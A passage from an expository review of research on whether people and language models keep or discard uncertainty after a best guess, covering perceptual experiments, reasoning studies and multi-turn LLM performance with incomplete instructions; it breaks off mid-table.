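The third experiment used the same symbols and always offered all six for the first answer. After 40% of errors, people chose again from the other five symbols, so they could not repeat their mistake the way the DQN agent did with its clothing pictures.

People's first answers were right 50.7% of the time, and their second answers 29.6% of the time. The second figure is about halfway between the 40.9% that the population model predicted and the 20% expected if people kept only the strongest symbol and then guessed at random. Yeon and Rahnev explain this result with a strategy in which people recall one place in the grid that held a symbol other than their first answer, and name that symbol. This strategy succeeds 33.3% of the time, because the correct symbol fills 14 of the 42 remaining places, and it fitted the answers best. It doesn't fit neatly with the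 idea that people keep only a summary, since a remembered symbol is leftover evidence about the alternatives.

Even someone who forgot nothing might fall short of 40.9%. The population model assumes that activity is equally variable for every symbol, but Solomon found that stronger visual signals are somewhat noisier, which lowers the accuracy of second guesses faster than that of first ones. By a rough calculation, if activity for the most common symbol varied 20% more than for the others, and first guesses stayed about as accurate, the predicted accuracy of second guesses would drop by five or six points, which is half the shortfall. Solomon measured contrast, though, and the noise may differ when people judge how common a symbol is.

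### How much a summary keeps

Yeon and Rahnev warn against reading their result as evidence that people keep only a point estimate. People can say how confident they are, which they could not do from a point estimate alone. The summary model allows for this because it passes on the strongest option's level of activity as well as its identity.

Such an agent knows roughly how uncertain it is but not what the alternatives are. In the braking example, a driver who is 80% sure that a shape is a shadow should brake if the other 20% is on "pedestrian", but hardly needs to if it is on "plastic bag". The summary "shadow, fairly sure" is the same in both cases, so a driver who keeps only that must either brake for every doubtful shape or risk hitting someone.

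Studies of confidence suggest that people keep a little more than their best guess, but less than a full posterior. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* finds that confidence depends mainly on how far the best option is ahead of the second best, so people must keep some information about the second best. In *Modality independent or modality specific* (West, Harrison and colleagues, 2023), eight people sorted sights and sounds into categories. Their confidence followed the strength of the evidence, adjusted for its noise, and models that computed a posterior probability fitted relatively poorly.

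Yeon and Rahnev also call their summary model "likely to be an oversimplification". People who watched the moving dots saw three surfaces, so they knew all three directions were there, even if they no longer knew how strong each one was.

### The case for full distributions

Many researchers nevertheless think that perception works with whole probability distributions. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) describes the strategies a brain could use, taking the example of someone looking for a bicycle in a crowded rack after dark. A *non-probabilistic* brain learns to go straight from what it sees to an action. A *task-dependent* brain assigns probabilities only to what the decision depends on, in this case the bicycle's location. A *fully Bayesian* brain also assigns them to the colours of the bicycles, the lighting and everything else that shaped the view,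 and a hybrid does so for some of these.

The fully Bayesian strategy requires a lot of computation, which in general grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, but it copes well with new tasks. Once the rider has found the bicycle, the next decision depends on where the exit is or which way a car is heading, and the brain already has probabilities for those. The brain can also combine successive glimpses properly and direct the eyes to where it will learn most.

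Koblinger and colleagues find good evidence that people represent uncertainty about what they are deciding, but little behavioural evidence for the fully Bayesian view. Koblinger and colleagues know of only two experiments suited to testing that view. In both, people saw several items of varying clarity and learned only afterwards which one to report, and their answers reflected how uncertain they should have been about that item. These results show that people represent uncertainty about each item, but a full posterior would also include how those uncertainties depend on one another.

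They judge the neural evidence to be richer but mostly circumstantial. In one study of monkeys, the uncertainty that researchers decoded from visual cortex helped to predict the animals' choices even when the stimulus stayed the same. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (Chetverikov and Jehee, 2023) used brain scans to decode what human visual cortex represents when a person judges a direction of motion. The decoded distributions had two peaks, which predicted the direction and size of people's errors. People's answers also formed two clusters across trials, as they would if people based each answer on one peak and discarded the other.

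Activity of this kind is compatible with the summary model, which doesn't limit how much information sensory areas hold. Yeon and Rahnev also accept that automatic processes, such as combining information from different senses, may use all of it. They still make a strong claim about deliberate choices. The decision in the colour task depends on which colour is most common, and even the task-dependent strategy would keep a posterior over which colour that is.

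### Making the other colours matter

*Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025) gives the most direct reply. In the original task, the most common colour was always among the options, so people could do well by looking for it and ignoring the rest. The task therefore cannot show that people are unable to retain information about the other colours, because it never required them to.

They ran three experiments with 30 students each. Besides the original kinds of trial, they included some that showed two colours, neither of them the most common, and asked which was more frequent.

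| Experiment | Circles of each colour | Two-colour trials | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 11, 11, 11 | with and without the most common colour | summary, by too little to matter |
| 2 | 20, 17, 9, 3 | with and without the most common colour | two strongest colours |
| 3 | 23, 19, 6, 1 | never with the most common colour; two-thirds offered the two rarest | population |

They chose the colour counts in the second experiment to make the models' predictions differ more. For pairs that include the most common colour, they estimated that the population and summary models differ by only 4 percentage points with the original task's counts and by more than 9 with the new ones. The model that remembers only the two strongest colours fitted best in that experiment, where this strategy fails only when the options are the two rarest colours. In the third experiment, the strategy would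 have been right half the time, and the population model was about a million times as likely as the two-colour model for the average participant.

So people can hold on to more than the summary model allows when they need to. But the third experiment changed the pictures as well as the questions, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the demands of the task. It is also unclear whether people kept *uncertainty*. Someone who noticed six green circles and one red one has remembered what was in the picture, which is different from giving green some probability of being the most common colour.

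The same doubt applies to *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions* (Khvostov, Ásgeirsson and Kristjánsson, 2025). Ten people saw 36 coloured discs for 0.8 seconds, then a single colour, and reported how many of the discs had been that colour. Their answers followed the true pattern whether the colours clustered round an average, were spread evenly or formed two groups with nothing at the average. With two groups, the reported counts rose from the middle to the peaks about a third as steeply as the true counts. A model in which people sampled some of the discs and extrapolated needed at least 19 discs to match any person's answers, far more than the three or four objects that people can hold in working memory. This is strong evidence that people retain more than an average and a spread, but the distribution they reported was one of colours on a screen.

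*Perception is rich and probabilistic* (Jabar and Fougnie, 2022) avoids the problem by showing a single object. Forty people saw a degraded shape for 40 milliseconds and placed six bets on a circle of 360 gradually changing shapes. The first bet was worth double, and each additional bet in the same place earned less. The first bet was off by 14.9 degrees on average and the sixth by 20.3, but the average of all six was off by only 14.1. The later bets therefore added information that the first lacked, even though they were individually less accurate. If people had kept only a best guess and a sense of confidence, they should have spread their later bets evenly on either side of the first, and the average would not have been more accurate than the first bet.

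The gain is less than one degree. Some of it could come from averaging out imprecise clicks, although a second experiment that let people undo a bet found a similar gain, from 18.2 to 17.0 degrees. Jabar and Fougnie also allow that people may be aware of only one possibility at a time and draw a new one for each bet. Even then, the information behind the later draws would have to be stored. This is the best evidence here that people keep alternative readings of one thing, and it suggests those readings improve a judgement only slightly.

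### Lost in seeing or lost in deciding?

If someone fails to use an alternative, they may never have taken it in, or they may have taken it in and lost it before choosing. Yeon and Rahnev favour the second explanation. They suggest that decision circuits have less capacity than the sensory areas that feed them because they have to handle every kind of feature, or that the details fade from short-term memory before the decision. But they inferred the sensory activity from people's choices rather than measuring it. Lee and colleagues point out that people who look only for the most common colour may take in little about the others. The sensory activity would then contain little detail about those colours, and a decision that used all of it would still look as if it used only a summary.

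One possible test is to tell people in advance which two colours they will have to compare. If their scores did not rise, the information was probably missing from the start. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the warning also lets people concentrate on those two colours while the picture is visible. Yeon and Rahnev included such a condition in their first experiment but left it out of their analysis.

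Brain recordings could give a clearer answer. Suppose a person mistakes white for blue and then has to choose between white and green. If activity in visual cortex carries more evidence for white than for green, but the person chooses no better than chance, the information was lost between visual cortex and the decision. If the activity does not distinguish white from green either, the information was lost in perception. This test needs stimuli whose internal representation is well understood. *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) presents a task developed for that purpose, which uses clouds of coloured dots. An equation with one free parameter describes people's choices in up to 12 conditions of the task.

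Choices alone can also fail to show that an observer still considers another stimulus possible. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* models an observer who considers many possible stimuli but may choose between only two. If the observer gives blue a probability of 0.5, white 0.3 and green 0.2, and the options are white and green, the observer chooses white with a confidence of 0.3. An observer who had discarded blue would also choose white, but with a confidence of 0.6.

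### The same pictures with a different question

None of these experiments tests distribution shift directly. In Yeon and Rahnev's studies, the pictures came from the same source whether people had two options or six, and only the question changed. The results therefore bear on whether rejected alternatives are still available when a person turns out to need them. Residual uncertainty can help an agent under shift only if those alternatives are still available, but their availability would not show that people cope well with unfamiliar pictures.

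In Lee and colleagues' second experiment, the order of the trials comes closer to a change between training and use. Some people began with trials that always offered the most common colour, then moved on to a mix that included pairs without it. On those pairs, the model that keeps two colours fitted this group clearly better than the population model did. For people who began with the mix, the two models fitted about equally well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first group carried over a habit of ignoring the rarer colours. The evidence is thin, because the two groups had 30 students between them and because, in the first experiment, starting with the mix did not lead people to keep more.

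## People who treat their own judgement as fact

The colour experiments suggest that people can lose track of rejected alternatives between seeing and deciding. People can also rule out alternatives by making a judgement and then reasoning as if it had to be right. Luu and Stocker (2018) studied this habit using patterns of tilted lines in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*.

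People saw 24 short lines for half a second, along with two black marks that set a reference direction. They first said whether the pattern's overall tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of the marks, then turned a line on the screen to show the pattern's exact angle. The true angle was never more than 21 degrees from the marks, and the researchers made some patterns harder to judge by varying the tilt of the individual lines. When the pattern was nearly in line with the marks, people's estimates formed two clusters, one on each side, with few in between. The estimates were too far from the marks, and more so when the lines varied more in tilt.

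### Ruling out half the angles

Write θ for the pattern's angle from the marks, with clockwise as positive, and m for a person's noisy impression of it. Luu and Stocker propose a *self-consistent observer*, who first picks the more probable category, Ĉ, and then estimates the angle from

p(θ | m, Ĉ) ∝ p(m | θ) p(θ | Ĉ).

The last term is zero for every angle on the rejected side, so the posterior is zero there too. The estimate is the posterior mean over the remaining angles. The full model adds noise in memory and in the hand movement that turns the line.

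Suppose all angles within 21 degrees are equally likely at first and the impression has a standard deviation of 6 degrees. An impression of 2 degrees clockwise leaves a probability of 0.37 that the pattern is anticlockwise. The self-consistent observer ignores that possibility, which moves the estimated angle from 2.0 to 5.6 degrees clockwise.

| Impression | Estimate with both sides kept | Estimate after deciding "clockwise" |
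|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 4.8° |
| 2° | 2.0° | 5.6° |
| 6° | 5.9° | 7.6° |
| 12° | 11.2° | 11.5° |
| 18° | 14.9° | 15.0° |

There is a gap between the clusters because even an impression exactly in line with the marks produces an estimate nearly 5 degrees to one side, as the first row shows. For the impression of 2 degrees, committing to the judgement raises the expected squared error by just over a third. When the impression is further from the marks, the judgement is almost certainly right, so committing to it changes little. The estimates in the last two rows are below the impressions because the observer knows that the angle cannot exceed 21 degrees.

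This is a plug-in decision inside a chain of inferences. The observer keeps a distribution over angles but replaces the distribution over categories with the most probable category.

### When someone else supplies the answer

The model reproduced the judgements of the five people in the first experiment and the spread of their estimates. They behaved as if the range of possible angles was wider than it was, so in the second experiment Luu and Stocker showed the true range on the screen before every pattern. Large estimates then moved inwards, as the model predicts for a narrower expected range.

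The third experiment tested whether people treat their judgement as certain. The five people from the second experiment no longer judged which side each pattern was on. A coloured arc showed them the side before the pattern appeared, and they knew the arc was always right. They later reported the arc's colour, to keep the task similar, and then estimated the angle. Their estimates shifted away from the marks nearly as much as when they had judged the side themselves. People therefore relied on their own fallible judgement about as heavily as on information they knew was correct.

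The bias was slightly smaller with the arc when the pattern was close to the marks, which the model also predicts. Luu and Stocker measured the earlier bias only on trials where people had judged correctly, which leaves out trials where the first impression fell on the wrong side.

The results of all three experiments come from only nine people, after Luu and Stocker excluded a tenth who did not do the estimation task correctly. Two of the first five seem to have just pointed at the middle of whichever side they had chosen. The model fits their answers well by treating their memories as very noisy, so the good fit is weak evidence of how they reached their estimates.

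### The evidence survives the judgement

A judgement could have this effect by overwriting what a person remembers, or by restricting how they use an intact memory. To distinguish these possibilities, Luu and Stocker (2021), in *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory*, told people half a second after each judgement whether it was right. Anyone who had judged wrongly then had to estimate an angle on the side they had just rejected.

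If the judgement had erased the evidence for that side, people could use only general knowledge, such as the middle of the range. Otherwise, they could apply the surviving evidence to the other side. With the noise from the earlier example, an impression of 2 degrees anticlockwise gives an estimate of 5.6 degrees anticlockwise at first and 4.1 degrees clockwise after the correction. With half the noise, the corrected estimate is 1.8 degrees clockwise.

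In the first of two experiments, people's corrected estimates were larger and more varied for noisier patterns. A model that used only the range of angles did much worse for all five people. But for four of them, a model that kept only the pattern's noise level did about as well as one that kept the full evidence. Across both experiments, Luu and Stocker found no sign that the mistaken judgement affected the corrected estimates.

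People in this task therefore still had the evidence they were ignoring, and could use it to revise their judgement as soon as someone told them they were wrong. Uber's system, by contrast, lost an object's tracking history when its label changed. But people's recovery depended on feedback, and an agent that acts on a wrong judgement outside the laboratory may not get any in time.

### Reasoning from the best guess

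Psychologists had already described the same habit in reasoning in 1973, when Gettys, Kelly and Peterson proposed the *best-guess hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, when people make inferences in stages, each starting from the conclusion of the one before, they take the most likely conclusion of the first stage as true and ignore the other possibilities.

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that it rained in the hills last night. A river floods with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. The correct probability of a flood is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, but someone who treats their best guess, that it rained, as fact gets 0.9. The error can grow in a longer chain of reasoning, since they treat another uncertain conclusion as fact at each step.

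Later studies asked people to make predictions about something whose category was uncertain. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) reviews several of them. In one story, a man calling at a house was most likely an estate agent. In one version he might instead have been a cable repair worker, and in another a burglar. People estimated how likely he was to notice how sturdy the doors were. A burglar is more likely to notice this than a cable worker, so the estimates should have been higher in the burglar version. In most conditions they were not, which suggests that people considered only the estate agent.

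Chen and colleagues then asked people to make a decision instead of a prediction. Marjorie is about to meet a student and has room in her bag for one careers book. She has forgotten which student is coming, but 65% of her class study science and 35% study business.

| Book | Useful to science students | Useful to business students | Useful overall at 65% science | Useful overall at 95% science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
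| Smith | 87% | 3% | 58% | 83% |
| Kendall | 1% | 96% | 34% | 6% |
| Jones | 66% | 86% | 73% | 67% |

Someone who assumes that the student studies science takes the Smith book, while someone who keeps both possibilities in mind takes the Jones book, even though it isn't the best choice for either kind of student. In the same way, the zookeeper's windows were the best choice even though they weren't the best for any single zoo.

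In two experiments with 172 people, participants chose the equivalent of the Jones book 70% of the time in uncertain stories like this one. So people often used more than one category, contrary to the best-guess hypothesis. But they also chose that option 34% of the time when the likelier category had a probability of 90 to 95%, which makes the Smith book the better choice. They had just reported the probabilities correctly, so they had not forgotten them.

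A simple average of the two columns would explain both results. It gives the Jones book 76%, the Kendall book 48.5% and the Smith book 45%, whatever the mix of students. Chen and colleagues suggest that showing every probability in a table may encourage such averaging. Many people may therefore have considered the alternatives but ignored how probable each one was. An agent that does this is too cautious when one reading is nearly certain.

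### Learning from the wrong cause

Committing to a judgement can also distort what people learn afterwards. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* gives the example of someone unsure which of two pastries they are eating. If they settle on the wrong one, they attribute the taste to a pastry they aren't eating. Someone who is only 70% sure which pastry it is should learn less from the taste than someone who can see it clearly.

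Bruckner, Heekeren and Ostwald, in *Belief states and categorical-choice biases determine reward-based learning under perceptual uncertainty*, tested whether people allow for uncertainty in their own perceptual judgements when they learn from rewards. On each trial, the 52 participants judged which of two striped patches had the stronger contrast, then chose a red or a blue shape. In some blocks of 25 trials, choosing red earned a point 80% of the time when the left patch was stronger and 20% of the time when the right patch was. In the other blocks, these odds were reversed. Participants had to work out from their rewards which rule applied.

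Suppose someone thinks both rules are equally likely and is 60% sure that the left patch is stronger. They choose red and earn a point. The probability of that reward was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 under the first rule and 0.44 under the second, so they should raise the probability of the first rule from 0.5 to 0.56. Someone who treats "left" as certain raises it to 0.8.

Bruckner and colleagues compared a learner that kept its uncertainty, one that discarded it, and a mixture of the two. The mixture fitted people's choices best, with an average weight of 0.58 on the first learner. The researchers acknowledge that asking people to state a judgement before every choice may have strengthened their tendency to commit to it.

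In simulations with hard-to-see patches, all the learners chose the better shape about 70 to 75% of the time. Only the Bayesian learner that kept its uncertainty learned the reward probabilities accurately. The others underestimated how reliable the rule was because they credited some rewards to the wrong patch.

That hidden difference could matter under distribution shift. People judged the patches correctly 86% of the time. A learner with that accuracy who treats every judgement as certain would find that red pays off on 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2, or about 72%, of the trials it labels "left". Now suppose the patches become easy to tell apart and the learner may take a sure 0.75 points instead of choosing a shape. It would take the sure points because it values red at about 0.72, although red is worth 0.8. Its earlier scores would not have revealed this error. The experiment did not include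 such a change, so this is a prediction from the model.

### Why commit at all?

Luu and Stocker's explanation begins with memory, which had become less reliable by the time people estimated the angle, two or three seconds after the pattern had gone. If the first impression was 2 degrees clockwise and memory adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the remembered angle is anticlockwise a quarter of the time. In those cases, an observer who used only that memory would say "clockwise" and point anticlockwise.

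People contradicted themselves in this way on only about 4% of trials, and Luu and Stocker attribute most of those to pressing the wrong button. Committing to the judgement preserves some information from when the evidence was fresh, but Luu and Stocker note in their later paper that it does not always make the estimate more accurate. An observer who also remembered how likely the judgement was to be right would keep that information without treating the judgement as certain.

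Committing also saves work. Ten yes-or-no judgements in a row have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and someone who commits at each step follows only one of them.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) offers a different argument, based on time. It considers an agent that cannot compute its posterior but can draw samples from it, each a way the world might be. The agent takes whichever action is best in most of its samples. With only one sample, this amounts to probability matching, the strategy that did so badly in the guessing game.

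There is evidence that people do something similar. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to predict its total baking time, their answers vary about as much as the posterior does. If each person had worked out the best single answer, the answers would have been much closer together. A person who samples from the posterior instead of always taking the best guess will sometimes act on a less likely possibility.

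Suppose exactly one of two actions is right, and the likelier one is right with probability p. An agent with the full posterior always picks the likelier action, so it is right with probability p. An agent with one sample from the posterior picks that action with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all values of p from 0.5 to 1 are equally common, the first agent is right 75% of the time and the second 67%.

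Now suppose a right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample.

| Samples per decision | Right choices | Points per decision | Time per decision | Points per 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.40 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.43 | 10 | 4.3 |

An agent earns the most reward over time by taking one sample per decision, because the first sample provides most of the possible gain in accuracy and each further one delays the next decision. Three samples become worthwhile only when acting takes more than nine times as long as sampling. If wrong choices carry no penalty, even one sample can be too many. Vul and colleagues give an example in which sampling and acting take one second each. An agent that guesses at random can make 100 choices in 100 seconds and get 50 right,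 while an agent that samples once before each choice makes only 50 and would need to get them all right to match that.

The argument depends on all mistakes being equally bad. In the braking example, a car that draws one sample sees no pedestrian 80% of the time and drives on, so its average loss is 16.2, compared with 1 if it always braked. Ten samples still miss the pedestrian 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.02, still enough to justify braking, ten samples miss her 82% of the time. An agent that has learned to decide quickly where mistakes do little harm would therefore be dangerous if mistakes became more harmful and it kept sampling as little as before.

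### A line that moves unnoticed

Luu and Stocker also reanalysed another group's experiment, in which conditions changed slightly between seeing and answering. People watched moving dots and estimated their direction, without first judging which side of a reference line it was on. Before they answered, the screen briefly went blank and the line moved by 6 degrees, a shift they didn't notice.

Their estimates still formed two clusters, and the clusters moved with the line. The self-consistent model can explain this if people silently judged "clockwise of the line" and later applied that judgement to the moved line. With the noise from the earlier example, an impression of 2 degrees clockwise gives an estimate of 5.6 degrees. If the line then moves 6 degrees clockwise, the estimate becomes 9.6 degrees, which is clockwise of the new line even though the original impression is now counterclockwise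 of it. An observer who still considered both sides possible would estimate 2 degrees in both cases.

A rival explanation of the bias is that the brain gives extra weight to neurons that respond to directions slightly away from the line. To explain this result, that weighting would have to change after the dots had gone, when only a memory of them was left. Luu and Stocker accept that their three experiments might not rule out a modified version of this explanation.

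### Switching one part of the problem

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) offer a more general test of how people handle change. They argue that near-perfect performance is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because after enough practice with feedback a person could have learned a good response for each situation, as if from a look-up table.

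Their alternative is to test *Bayesian transfer*. The experimenter trains people, then changes one component of the problem, such as the prior, the reliability of the evidence or the payoff. Someone who has learned the components separately can recombine them and adjust at once, while someone who has learned a look-up table has no entry for the new combination and needs more feedback. The experiments described here changed the prior or the reliability of the evidence, not the payoff.

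Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, asked people to find a hidden octopus. Eight dots scattered around its position served as evidence, and people could learn from feedback where each of two octopuses tended to hide. The best estimate lies between the centre of the dots and the centre of the octopus's usual area. The weight on the dots should be

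w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²/8),

where σₚ is the spread of the octopus's positions and σ the spread of the dots. For the octopus that roamed more widely, σₚ was 2.5% of the screen's width. The weight should then be 0.85 when the dots have a spread of 3% and 0.58 when they have a spread of 6%.

People trained with spreads of 0.6% and 3%, and the researchers introduced the 6% spread after 900 trials. The 26 people in the first experiment did not give the 6% dots reliably less weight than the 3% dots. Their weights also did not fall with further practice, although they should have if people were filling in a look-up table from feedback.

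In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told 12 new people that one octopus tends to stay in one area while the other "moves quite a bit". This group gave the new dots less weight from the start, but still far too much. A third group saw all three spreads from the beginning and also relied too much on the dots, so the change in conditions was not the only cause of the error.

Kiryakova and colleagues describe an earlier, simpler experiment in which people adjusted more readily. Participants first learned one prior with two levels of noise in the evidence. The experimenters then changed the prior and showed participants only one of those noise levels. When the other level returned, participants immediately weighted the evidence differently than before, even without feedback.

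A person may fail such a test by combining the prior and the evidence badly, or by combining them well after misjudging how reliable each one is. *Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate these errors. Participants used five splashes to guess where a coin had landed in a pond. The researchers estimated from each person's training answers how reliable that person took the prior and the splashes to be. They then predicted how far the person's weight on the splashes should change when the prior and splashes were combined in a new way, and divided the actual change by the prediction. This *transfer score* is 1 for someone who adjusts fully and 0 for someone who doesn't adjust. During the test, people saw their score on the task but not where the coin had been.

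| What was new in the test | Typical transfer score, first sample | Typical transfer score, repeat sample |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar prior with splashes seen before only with another prior | 0.59 and 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.50 |
| Splashes with a spread between two familiar ones | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Splashes more widely spread than any seen before | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In each cell of the first row, the first figure is for people who learned the two priors one after the other, and the second is for people who learned them together. Learning them together did not make a reliable difference.

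The other two rows come closest to a test of distribution shift. People adjusted almost fully when the new evidence fell within the range of their training, but less than half as much as they should have when it fell outside. Scores varied widely from person to person, and the difference between the two groups was statistically reliable only in the repeat sample. Lin and colleagues had to exclude some people because the score becomes unstable for anyone who relies almost entirely on the splashes.

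These failures arise before people choose a final answer, when they treat the centre of the dots or splashes as more certain than it is and give too little weight to what they know about where the target tends to be. A plug-in rule for choosing the answer would not cause them, because the posterior here is bell-shaped and the best guess is a good answer.

Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn an approximation to the posterior that is accurate only where training has covered it. A full Bayesian model does not fit the results well, because a Bayesian who had learned how the splashes were produced should have done equally well inside and outside the familiar range. A table of remembered examples and a straight-line rule both fitted worse still. Lin and colleagues also note that people adjust at once in tasks that use familiar cues, such as finding an object by sight and sound, or that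 display the prior on the screen. In those tasks, lifetime experience or the display supplies the information about reliability that people in the pond task had to learn from a few hundred throws.

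## Language models given incomplete instructions

In Luu and Stocker's later experiment, people recovered from a wrong judgement because someone told them it was wrong. Users of language models are seldom so explicit. They often start with a vague request and add details as they go, and they may not point out when a new detail contradicts something the model has assumed. A model that receives an incomplete request can ask a question, offer several conditional answers or fill the gap with a guess. If it guesses, its later answers show how easily it abandons the guess.

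### One instruction in five messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests, sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

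A language model split each instruction into single facts and reworded them so that each made sense alone, and the researchers then checked and edited the result. The first piece always gives the overall aim. In most of the tasks, another language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation. The model under test isn't told that more details will follow.

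One of the maths problems is to find how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

| Detail added | What the details so far allow |
|---|---|
| The question is how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight | no answer |
| The fight is with his sister | no answer |
| He makes 20 snowballs an hour | no answer without a target |
| He wants 60 | 3 hours, if none are lost |
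| 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that has already answered "3 hours" may adjust that answer instead of starting again. It might add 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in the first 3 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This total is too low because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

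Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction in pieces. Scores fell by an average of 39%, or roughly 25 points out of 100. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0. Two models that reason at length before answering lost about as much as the others.

The rewording explains little of this loss, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list. A long conversation isn't enough to cause the loss either. Two models translated a document a few sentences at a time as well as they did with the whole document in front of them. A later sentence rarely changes how to translate an earlier one, whereas the last detail in the snowball problem changes the entire answer.

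### Less able or less consistent?

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose two models both average 60% on ten tasks. One solves the same six tasks in every run and no others, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves nine of the tasks in about two runs out of three, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

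Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. But on a task where each answer is either right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100, so if its successes fall from ten to two, the whole decline counts as unreliability.

Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice did not make them reliable when instructions were split across messages. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with whole instructions and about 30 with split ones. A small difference in an early message can change the rest of the conversation.

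### Why an early answer sticks

In the code and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when their first attempt at an answer came in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the final fifth. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not control when the models answered, and instructions that were harder to interpret may have led to both earlier attempts and lower scores.

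In four tasks, the final attempts in split conversations were also 20% to 300% longer than answers to the whole instruction. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which would happen if models kept code written for an assumption they had abandoned. In one conversation about counting calories, a small model began by inventing four pastries. It kept updating these alongside the user's real figures and finished with only half of the calculation.

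The best evidence comes from a test in which the user ended the conversation by restating every detail. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, so some of the original loss came from overlooking details scattered through the conversation. But the model scored 90.9% when it received the same details in an opening message. The remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own attempts. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 18 points.

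This resembles Gumaan's finding that small models repeated a failed call because its text was in their context. It is good evidence that models fail to recover from early answers, but weaker evidence that they discard uncertainty. A model could consider several readings, write down one and then give too much weight to its own text.

The distribution shift here is also informal. Developers mostly test models on complete instructions, but users often give incomplete ones. Nobody outside the companies that develop the models knows how many conversations with incomplete instructions the training data included.

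### Were the guesses reasonable?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, defend the early guesses. They argue that training models to be helpful often penalises evasive replies, so it is rational for a model to answer a vague request provisionally, based on what a typical user would want. They also object that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption. The users just supply the next detail, which a model may take as acceptance of its answer so far.

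Their argument divides the task into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) P(I | C), summed over the possible intentions I,

where C is the conversation so far and R the response. The sum includes every intention the user might have. In their account, a model that lacks information instead settles on the intention most likely for an average user, which would be a plug-in decision. They argue that larger models cannot fix this, because the missing information is not in the conversation.

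Missing information can explain why models fail on the early messages, but not why they still fail on the last one. By then the user has supplied every detail, and models do almost as well when given those details in a list as when given the original instruction.

The remedy that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested supports the same conclusion. One model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as a single complete request, and a second model answers it. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and successful complete instructions, using five examples per task. One rule is to collect the facts that the user provided and ignore the assistant's responses. The table gives average scores on four of the original tasks.

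| Model | Whole instruction | Split instruction | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 on whole instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

The mediator recovered 20 to 24 points without any new facts about the task. A tool that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points. The difference suggests that much of the harm came from the assistant's own guesses remaining in the conversation, as Laban and Hayashi had proposed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not test users who correct mistakes, so the effect of users leaving mistakes uncorrected is still unknown.

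GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score, which is no better than the older models. But it is about a year old, so its result does not show whether models released in the second half of 2026 still lose as much.

### Paying for a question

A model that detects a gap in its instructions can ask about it, though asking has a downside. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a block-building game to test whether models ask when it is worthwhile. Instructions sometimes leave out a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks", and the natural guess is to copy the previous structure. That guess is always right for one speaker, Pia, but wrong for 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Lisa. Each speaker also gives 8 complete instructions.

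The builder earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. If the natural guess is right with probability p, guessing earns 20p − 10 points on average. Asking earns 5 if the builder then gets the structure right, so the builder should ask whenever p is below 0.75.

| Strategy for incomplete instructions | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
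|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Always ask | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |

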